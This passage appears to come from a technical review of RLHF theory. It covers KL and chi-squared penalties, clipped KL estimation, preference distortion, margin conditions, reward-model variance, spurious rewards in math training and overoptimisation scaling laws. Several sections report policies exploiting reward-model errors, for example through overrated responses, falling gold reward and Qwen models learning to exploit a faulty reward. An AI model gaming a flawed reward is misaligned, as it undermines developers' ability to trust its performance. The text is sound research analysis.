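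Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response a thousand times more likely adds only 6.9 nats each time the policy gives it. Very large errors in the proxy reward, if they are common enough, can outweigh any penalty that grows so slowly. Gao and colleagues had already found in experiments that a KL penalty did not eliminate overoptimisation.

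Their alternative adds a charge based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

This equals $(\rho-1)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average coverage ratio in the earlier inequality between data error and policy error. The penalty therefore increases with the quantity that determines how much a reward error can grow when the policy changes. It is larger for policies that the data cover less well, which is a form of pessimism that doesn't require a search over reward functions. With rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy's probability ratio under this penalty is at most of order $1+R/\beta$, while under a KL penalty it can be of order $e^{R/\beta}$.

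The table shows W's share of responses in the least favourable case under each penalty.

| Price β | KL penalty | KL plus chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.045% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.09% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9.9% |

With the extra penalty, W's share grows gradually as $\beta$ falls, so a poor choice of $\beta$ does less damage. But the penalty applies in the same way to good and bad responses. If W's true reward were 10, a policy trained at $\beta=1$ would produce W less than once in a thousand tries and miss nearly all of that reward.

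Like DPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, called χPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. DPO expresses reward through $\log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio, and χPO uses $z+\log z$ instead, with a limit on extreme values. They prove a regret of order

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\rho^*\log(M/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\rho^*$ is the coverage ratio of the comparator, $V$ bounds the rewards that the candidate policies imply, and $M$ counts those policies. The regret is in true reward, with no penalty subtracted, and only the comparator needs good coverage. To achieve this bound, though, the developer must tune $\beta$ to the comparator's coverage, which is usually unknown. The rate is the slower $1/\sqrt N$. The exponential factor in the reward range also remains, and at $R=5$ it multiplies the number of comparisons by $e^{20}$, or 485 million.

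They also construct a problem on which DPO fails for every value of $\beta$. It has two equally common prompts, and the reference policy gives a safe response half the time. On one prompt, the safe response is only slightly better than the alternatives. On the other, it is worth 0.5, while one rare response is worth 1 and another is worth 0. Each rare response has a probability of $1/(2N)$, so there is at least a 6% chance that neither appears in the $N$ comparisons, in which case the data contain no information about which one is worth 1.

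If DPO happens to favour the wrong rare response, a weak penalty lets the policy shift to it and lose at least 1/16 compared with always giving the safe response. A strong penalty prevents this, but it also prevents the policy from using the safe response's slight advantage on the other prompt. The resulting loss is at least $0.043/\log N$. Increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million lowers this bound only from 0.0063 to 0.0031. The regret of χPO on the same problem falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the same increase in data would reduce it 32-fold.

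The example changes with $N$ and relies on an unlucky tie, and the losses under a strong penalty are tiny. The example proves that DPO's worst-case rate is poor, but it doesn't show that such problems arise in real training runs. It is also consistent with the fast rates for KL-regularised RLHF, because those rates measure regret against a benchmark subject to the same penalty.

In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, χPO's main advantage over DPO was robustness to bad settings. With $\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data, χPO had a win rate of 56.5% and DPO had 55.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. After four passes, χPO had 48.0% and DPO had 38.0%. With $\beta=0.005$, DPO fell from 14.7% after one pass to 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed between 50% and 53%. Since the two methods did about equally well at DPO's best setting, a developer who uses outside checks to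 choose $\beta$ and when to stop training may gain little from χPO's stronger penalty.

### The penalty that training code applies

Developers can't calculate the KL divergence exactly, so they estimate it by averaging the logarithm of each sampled response's probability ratio. They often clip each logarithm to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$ so that a few extreme samples don't destabilise training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the difference between the objective that the code measures and the true penalised objective. The bound has three parts, for sampling, reward error and clipping.

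With $n$ prompts and $K$ responses per prompt, the sampling part is at most

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2n)}$$

for a given policy. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and 95% confidence, this is 0.067. Spreading the same 40,000 responses over 40,000 prompts reduces it to 0.044, because extra responses to a prompt can't make up for too few prompts.

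The reward part of the bound is the root mean squared error on the reward model's training data, multiplied by the square root of a coverage ratio. An error of 0.1 and a ratio of 100 give a bound of 1, the whole reward range. The ratio accounts for changes in both prompts and responses. Tang and colleagues show that if users' prompts differ from those in the comparisons, the prompt and response mismatches can multiply.

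The error in the measured objective grows in proportion to the reward error, not its square, because it comes from inaccurate scores, not from choosing a worse policy. If a reward model overrates every response by 0.1, training still finds the ideal policy, but the measured objective is too high by 0.1. So even when regret is small, developers can't assume that the learned reward measures the policy's quality accurately.

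More data does not shrink the part of the error that comes from clipping. Once a response's log ratio exceeds $\tau$, making the response more likely no longer raises the penalty for each use. For example, a policy that always answers W has a log ratio of 9.2. At $\beta=1$, the exact penalty reduces its learned value from 10 to 0.8, but clipping at $\tau=5$ reduces it only to 5. Clipping thus weakens the penalty on the responses where the policy has moved furthest from the reference. A higher threshold reduces this error but makes the estimate noisier. The ratio lemma assumes the exact penalty, so it doesn't automatically apply to a policy trained with a clipped one.

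### People who want different things

All these results assume a single true reward function. When people disagree, RLHF still fits one reward function to everyone's choices, and staying close to the reference policy can make the result better or worse.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give each user a separate set of utilities between 0 and 1. Each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model in which a number $s$ multiplies the difference in utility, so a larger $s$ means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. They consider the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons, so any distortion comes from the method or the kind of data.

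Some distortion is unavoidable. Take $s=5$, and suppose 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The few enthusiasts almost always choose the special response, while the others choose against it only slightly more than half the time. With these group sizes, every pair of responses splits the votes evenly, so the votes give no hint that the special response has 2.5 times the average utility of any other. If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

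$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

which is 2.5 at $s=5$. Without a limit on the distance from the reference policy, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, or 6.4.

With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $s$. The example of Gölz and colleagues has three responses, here with $s=10$ and specific numbers:

| Response | Utility to 4,999 of 5,000 users | Utility to the other user | Average utility | Wins against c |
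|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.022% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.025% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 | – |

Suppose c appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from their rare wins against c, and b wins slightly more often because one person in 5,000 values it very highly. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. If the reference policy gives a and b about half the time each and almost never gives c, the KL limit can prevent the policy from moving to c while still letting it choose between a and b. RLHF then trains the policy to choose b, which has one five-hundredth of the average utility of a. In direct comparisons, a would beat b 73% of the time, but the dataset contains almost none.

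Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that avoids this failure. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit would beat in a vote, using win rates directly instead of fitted scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is as low as any method can guarantee, whatever the reference policy and the source of the comparisons. They leave open how RLHF performs when the comparisons come from the reference policy.

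*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers that question for RLHF with clipped rewards. It traces the exponential distortion to the mismatch between the reference policy and the source of the comparisons. If the logarithm of the probability ratio between the two is at most $B$, the distortion is of order $sB$, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of penalty strengths. $B$ grows slowly with the ratio, from about 10 for a ratio of 22,000 to about 14 for a ratio of a million. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order $s$, which is the best possible up to a constant. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

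In the basic pipeline the two distributions match. They usually don't when developers download a reward model, as the developers of Rufus-Air did, because it was trained on comparisons of other models' responses. Malik's team found that policies did much worse when the reward model and the policy had different base models. That fits the theory's emphasis on where the comparisons come from, but the experiment did not separate the effect of disagreement among users from that of ordinary reward error on unfamiliar responses.

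## Which reward errors change the outcome

The regret bounds of Zhu, Zhan, Wu and their colleagues all grow with the size of the reward model's errors, whether or not those errors affect what the policy does. If two responses have true rewards of 2 and 1 and the reward model scores them 5 and 1, the error is large, but a policy that picks the higher score still picks the better response. Only an error that changes the ranking can make such a policy pick the worse response, and it takes many fewer labels to learn a ranking than to estimate the size of a gap.

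### Ranking takes fewer comparisons than estimating

Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1, so labelers prefer the better one 73% of the time. After 50 comparisons, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.3. But maximum likelihood ranks the responses by majority vote, and the chance that most of the 50 labels favor the worse response is only about 0.014%. Even Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound, guarantees that this chance is below 0.5%.

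More comparisons reduce the chance of a wrong ranking much faster than they reduce the standard error. Starting from 50 comparisons, it takes only about 19 more to make a wrong ranking ten times less likely, but 4,950 more to make the standard error ten times smaller.

Worst-case regret still shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, because a worst-case guarantee must cover every gap, including those too small for $N$ comparisons to detect. The table gives the chance of a wrong ranking, with ties broken at random, and the average regret, which is that chance times the gap.

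| True gap | Better response wins | Wrong ranking, 50 comparisons | Average regret | Wrong ranking, 500 comparisons | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 52% | 40% | 0.028 | 22% | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 24% | 0.048 | 1.3% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.03% | 0.0003 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |

The gap that causes the most regret shrinks from about 0.2 with 50 comparisons to about 0.07 with 500. Ten times the data therefore reduces the worst-case regret only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, from 0.048 to 0.015, although regret at any fixed gap falls exponentially. The gaps in a real task don't shrink as developers collect more labels, so the worst-case rate can be far too pessimistic for that task.

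Only policies that always give the top-scoring response have this advantage. Under a KL penalty, the probability of each response depends on the size of the reward gap between them. Suppose $\beta=1$, the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and the true gap is 1. The ideal policy then gives the better response 73% of the time, while a learned gap of 1.3 would raise that to 79%. This difference adds to the KL-regularised regret even though the learned reward ranks the responses correctly.

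Majority votes can also mislead when an action's outcome is random. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024), one action usually earns slightly less than another but occasionally earns far more. Suppose it earns 10 with 10% probability and 0.9 otherwise, for an average of 1.81, while the other action always earns 1. A labeler who always picks the better outcome will prefer the second action 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead ask labelers to compare the average quality of batches of outcomes. With 22 outcomes per batch, the first action wins 90% of the time. Their algorithm finds the best action in each state without fitting a reward function. The number of trials it needs grows with the inverse square of the smallest amount by which a best action's win rate exceeds one half. They assume that each state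 has a single best action and that labelers always recognise the better batch.

### Theorems for clear preferences

The margin is the gap in true reward between the best response and its nearest rival. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a better regret bound for tasks in which small margins are uncommon. For every rival response, the share of prompts on which the best response beats it with probability at most $\frac12+t$ must be no more than $c\,t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. At $\alpha=\frac12$, the maximum share of these close calls is proportional to $t$, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, close calls disappear.

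Let $E$ be the reward model's squared error, summed over all responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. The regret of always giving the top-scoring response is then at most of order

$$E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}.$$

If $E$ is 0.01, this bound is 0.22 with no margin condition ($\alpha=0$), 0.1 at $\alpha=\frac12$ and 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1, ignoring constants. The improvement looks large partly because the theorem's bound at $\alpha=0$ is weak. Picking the wrong response loses no more reward than the sum of the reward model's errors on the two responses, so regret is at most $\sqrt{2E}$, or 0.14, even with no margin condition. The theorem gives a better rate than this only when $\alpha$ is above one half.

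A margin doesn't remove the need for data either. For a reward function with $d$ input features and smoothness $b$ (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated), Luo and colleagues bound the regret of a deep network by a term of order

$$N^{-\frac{b}{(d+2b)(3-2\alpha)}},$$

apart from logarithms. With $d=10$, $b=2$ and no close calls, halving this term takes 128 times as many comparisons. With 4,000 features, it takes $2^{2002}$ times as many. Neural networks evidently exploit more structure in real preferences than smoothness.

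The theorem also assumes a finite set of responses and enough comparisons to connect all of them. Even if labelers compare every pair equally often, the bound on $E$ grows as the number of responses to the power of 1.5, which makes it useless for a language model. The bound also includes the curvature factor $\kappa$.

It is hard to tell from agreement rates whether human preferences meet the margin condition. Luo and colleagues cite InstructGPT's training data as an example of high consensus, but its labelers agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. That rate could mean that every pair has a comfortable margin, or that 55% of pairs are toss-ups. Repeated labels on the same pairs could distinguish these cases.

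In a simulation with two possible responses, Luo and colleagues replaced the preference probabilities on 10% to 80% of the pairs with values between 40% and 60%. Regret rose and became more variable. But the replacement also removed information. At 80%, only about 3,300 of the 16,384 labels were still informative. The experiment shows that ambiguous labels are less useful, but it doesn't quite show that clear margins explain RLHF's efficiency.

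### A margin for every candidate

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang rules out close calls altogether. Every reward function that the developer might fit must have a single best response to almost every prompt, ahead of all others by at least a fixed amount. With $n$ comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected regret of the top-ranked response is then at most

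$$2\,\Delta_{\max}\,M\,e^{-cn},\qquad c=\frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\log 2+2B)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret, $M$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class, and $B$ limits the size of the rewards. The important number is $\gamma$. Any reward function that leads to a worse response has an average loss at least $\gamma$ higher than the true one when predicting labelers' choices.

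A consequential mistake on a rare response makes $\gamma$ tiny. Suppose the candidates include the reward function that overrates response W, which appears in one comparison in 5,000. Then $\gamma$ is at most about 0.001, and by the formula, halving the bound takes more than ten billion comparisons. The formula is very loose here, since a few comparisons with W would expose the mistake. But collecting even a few would take tens of thousands of labels, so exponential decay can start very late.

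When the learner collects new comparisons in each round, Kang proves that the total regret of the top-ranked response stays below a fixed number, no matter how many rounds there are. KL-regularised regret can keep growing like $\log T$ over $T$ rounds, because the policy's probabilities still need refining after the ranking is right. The constants are worse than for a fixed dataset, because the policy may produce informative responses less often as it changes, and the proof allows for this. With $\eta=1$ and $B=1$, this allowance makes the exponent about 3,000 times smaller.

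The margin assumption is much stronger than it looks. If we gradually adjust a network's weights until its top-scoring response to some prompt changes from A to B, the two responses have equal scores at the moment of change, which violates the assumption. So if the weights can vary continuously, every reward function in the class must have the same best response to almost every prompt, leaving nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes that fall into separate groups, such as a finite list of candidates.

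Kang acknowledges that the simulated class breaks this assumption, because it includes a reward function that gives every action the same score. The simulation used six actions and a true reward function chosen for its margin. Kang rejected 46 randomly generated problems before finding one where the best action led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. On that problem, regret fell to almost zero well before the hundredth round. With a fixed dataset of up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than one proportional to $1/n$ ($R^2$ of 0.88 versus 0.66 on a logarithmic scale). This suggests that regret can still fall exponentially under some violations of the assumption, at least when the true margin is large.

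Language models have no large margin of this kind. Changing a comma or replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the best response almost as good, and a 100-token response has an enormous number of such variants. Kang suggests applying the condition to plausible responses that people can tell apart. This reading is reasonable because confusing near-equivalents loses almost no reward. If all the responses within 0.01 of the best count as equally good, a reward model only needs to rank one of them above everything clearly worse. Regret could then fall quickly to about 0.01 and slowly after that. A proof would still have to show that no clearly worse response, however rare, gets the top score.

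### A correct ranking can still be a poor training signal

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. PPO and similar algorithms make a response more likely when its score is above the policy's average. For one prompt and a policy with a separate adjustable parameter $\theta_y$ for each response, the slope of the average learned reward is

$$\frac{\partial\hat J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\big(\hat r(y)-\hat J(\pi)\big).$$

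Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If their scores are −1, 0 and 1, the slope for C is 0.14. A reward model that uses most of its range to separate gibberish from real answers might instead score them at 0.98, 0.99 and 1. It still ranks them correctly, but the slope for C is now 0.0014, so training starts 100 times more slowly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses. They prove that raising any reward, including the true one, by a given amount takes time at least on the order of one over the cube root of this variance. The result applies to policies that generate text token by token and are trained with exact gradients and very small steps. In the proof, they show that the objective's slope stays small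 for a long time because its curvature shrinks along with its slope.

They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to one excellent response and misranks the rest. Training is fast because that one score determines where it goes, though it takes longer the rarer the excellent response is under the starting policy. Another theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy, because a model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses may give nearly equal scores to another's.

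In their experiments, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, called a gold reward model, in place of the true reward. They trained five new reward models on its preferences, varying what share of the comparisons were between responses written by the starting policy, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The other comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. The researchers also built a reward model that keeps the gold model's ranking of responses but shrinks the differences between their scores. All the scores were on a common scale.

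| Reward model | Variance on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold ranking | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

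The compressed reward model raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations are rough because there were so few reward models, and the negative ones are partly due to the compressed model, which the team built to be accurate but to raise the gold reward slowly.

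Both properties matter because, under a strong KL penalty, the gain in true reward is proportional to the covariance of the true and learned rewards. This covariance is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The learned reward's standard deviation is 0.79 for the first model in the table and 0.33 for the compressed one, so the first produces the larger gain if its correlation with the gold reward is more than 42% of the compressed model's.

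Slow training is easier to fix than a wrong ranking. A developer can multiply the scores or train for longer, and GRPO already divides each score by the spread among responses to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for GRPO. They also found that, for the same gold reward, accurate reward models typically left the policy closer to the reference policy. Accuracy therefore matters more when the main limit is distance from the reference policy than when it is training time.

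The team then trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance and produced the largest rise in learned reward, but not in gold reward. The best reward model depended on the starting policy. Low variance isn't a problem for best-of-N sampling because it uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. This may help explain why accuracy predicted best-of-N results much better than PPO results in Malik's experiments.

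### When the data makes up for a wrong reward

Some policies do well even when trained on the wrong reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on stored trajectories from simulated robots. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, the resulting policies often did far better than the policy that produced the data. In a few cases they beat policies trained on the true reward.

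The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. Pessimistic algorithms assign low values to anything that might lead outside the data. When the hopping robot falls, its trajectory ends, so the data contain nothing after the fall. A pessimistic policy therefore avoids falling, whatever rewards it was trained on. In one of the datasets, a trajectory's score was almost proportional to its length, so the task mostly required staying upright.

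Plain imitation doesn't achieve this, as Li and colleagues illustrate with a grid containing a key and some lava. Trajectories that touch the lava end early, while those that reach the key can continue forever. An imitator copies the actions in the data, including those that lead to lava. A pessimistic algorithm plans ahead to stay within the data, and it reached the key with all three wrong rewards.

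Wrong rewards caused failures when the data had no such bias. In a running task where every trajectory lasted 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. They also generally did worse on datasets pooled from many different policies, where both good and bad policies can stay within the data. One of the five algorithms failed almost completely on a walking task, even with favorable data. Li's group proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy if the reward is right, or if every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward is also good under the right one.

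This complicates the case for broad coverage. Data that cover more behaviour allow a better policy if the reward is right, but they leave more bad policies for training to select if the reward is wrong. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect to pessimism, and fine-tuning on good example answers makes the reference policy a good one to stay close to. But the experiments used known rewards on robot tasks, so they don't measure how much this protects language models.

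### Random rewards in mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an even stranger result for language models. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that initially scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 test. The table shows its gains under different rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
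| A chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A study that tested only correct rewards would credit them with the full 29.1 points, although random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of that gain. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, usually gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after all the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

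Part of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. If the model had used code every time with the same accuracy, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. Making each answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the score by 15.0 points without any training.

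*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a page by the same team, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt raised the model's performance by 19.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on this kind of training, including Shao's, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did. Better prompts and more careful reading of the model's answers could therefore produce some of the same gains without any training.

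It is less clear why random rewards help at all, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, so random rewards should lower each response's probability as often as they raise it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%. Clipping therefore favors what the model already tends to write. When they removed it, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

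Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal, and find that clipping mainly makes the policy more deterministic, which doesn't reliably improve accuracy. They also observed gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, but cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

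Memorisation is another possible cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. The review describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

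*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo-2 on random rewards and found that the effect depended on both the starting model and the prompt. Even when the questions were strings of random tokens, putting an instruction to solve a math problem before them changed how the model responded to training. On this account, random updates can strengthen a skill only if the prompt already brings it out.

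The starting policy also affects how much harm a wrong reward does. A policy that never produces an overrated response can't learn to exploit the error. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not learn to exploit a faulty reward, even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did. A weak policy may therefore make a flawed reward model look safe.

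These mathematics experiments used automatic rewards, not reward models fitted to human preferences. They still suggest that repeating the training with random or shuffled scores would be a useful control for RLHF, with only the gain beyond that run's attributed to the reward model. Li's team recommends training with wrong rewards to measure bias in a dataset, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward baselines for reinforcement learning on language models.

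The information that taught Christiano's simulated robots to walk must have come from the human comparisons. The robots started without useful skills and learned by acting in the simulator, not from a fixed set of good trajectories, and random scores would not have favored walking over other behavior.

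## How far the reward model can be optimised before true reward falls

A fixed reward model can improve a policy early in training and make it worse later through overoptimisation. Optimisation pressure grows as training moves the policy further from the reference policy to increase the learned reward. Researchers measure this pressure by the KL divergence between the two policies or, in best-of-N sampling, by the number of samples.

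### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true reward throughout training would have required new human judgements at every stage, so they replaced the people with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one built for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

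They tried both best-of-N sampling and PPO. Under either method the gold score could rise, peak and then fall while the proxy score kept climbing. The labels contained no noise, so inconsistent raters can't explain the fall. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a'-b'\log d).$$

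The coefficients depend on the reward model. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence follows from the number of samples, as $\log N-(N-1)/N$. The table works through the first curve with $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, which are round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
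| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

The gain in true reward peaks at $d=a/2b=2$, or 4 nats, and falls to zero at $d=a/b=4$, or 16 nats. Between these points, picking from more samples gives worse responses. The peak is broad, so a developer who stops near it loses little. Anything from 17 to about 2,700 samples gives at least 90% of the best possible gain. Malik's best-of-16 experiments, in which accuracy predicted the quality of the chosen responses well, used only 1.8 nats.

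The PPO curve falls more slowly, and its gain disappears at $e^2$, or 7.4, times the divergence at its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-N sampling. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the PPO formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite. They tested the best-of-N formula more severely. They chose it using data on up to 1,000 samples, then ran a new experiment with up to 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores accurately.

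### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before true reward fell. For PPO, $a'$ stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while $b'$ shrank steadily. True reward peaks at $d=e^{a'/b'-1}$, so a modest change in $b'$ can move the peak a long way. Raising $a'/b'$ from 3 to 3.5, for example, multiplies the divergence at the peak by 2.7.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. Gao's team also found weak evidence that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, however they reached that loss. All these reward models came from one family and were trained on one kind of data. That may be why the result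 looks simpler than those of Malik's team, who mixed base models and found that accuracy could be misleading.

A larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold score at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger one gained less because it was better to begin with. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by contrast, the largest of four policies trained with a reasoning judge peaked at about step 130, the next largest at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. The results may be compatible, since a larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

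Gao's team trained policies with KL penalties of different strengths. At a given divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on how far the policy had moved. The stronger penalty also made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. The team warns that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

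Too strong a penalty keeps a policy from gaining as much as it could from a good reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, policies trained by an online form of DPO reached a peak gold rating of 357 Elo points with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and 1,122 with a coefficient of 0.002. The recorded divergences at those peaks, after smoothing, were about 0.06 and 0.9 nats, so the first policy had barely changed from its starting point. The weakest penalty tested worked best, so those runs don't show where weakening it further would start to hurt performance.

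### Errors that slow progress and errors that reverse it

Noise in the learned reward doesn't by itself make the true reward fall. Suppose that the true and learned rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, and that the true reward has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Multiplying each response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ then shifts the average true reward by the covariance divided by $\beta$. The divergence $K$ is the variance of the learned reward divided by $2\beta^2$. Eliminating $\beta$ gives

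$$\text{gain in true reward}=\rho\,\sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

If the learned reward has a correlation of 0.7 with the true reward, optimising it produces 70% of the gain in true reward that optimising the true reward directly would have produced. This fraction stays the same however far the policy is optimised, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues make a similar argument and conclude that simple noise can explain the early gap between proxy and gold scores, but not the later fall in gold scores.

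The fall in true reward has been attributed mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers in that data might always be better, so the reward model learns to reward length. Training the policy against it then produces answers much longer than any in the data, and at those lengths, adding more no longer improves the answer. The correlation between learned and true reward weakens as the policy moves away from the data, and can turn negative.

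Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on a proxy. The important term is $e^{e(y)/\beta}$, where $e(y)$ is the proxy's error on response $y$. Weakening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ therefore amplifies large overestimates far more than small ones, as it did with the overrated response W.

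They also compute the highest reward any method could reach at each divergence when it is evaluated on the same reward it optimises. In experiments on summarisation and safety, best-of-N sampling came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Gao's team likewise found that PPO uses far more divergence than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement. The same divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation in different methods, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

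### What more comparisons can buy

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

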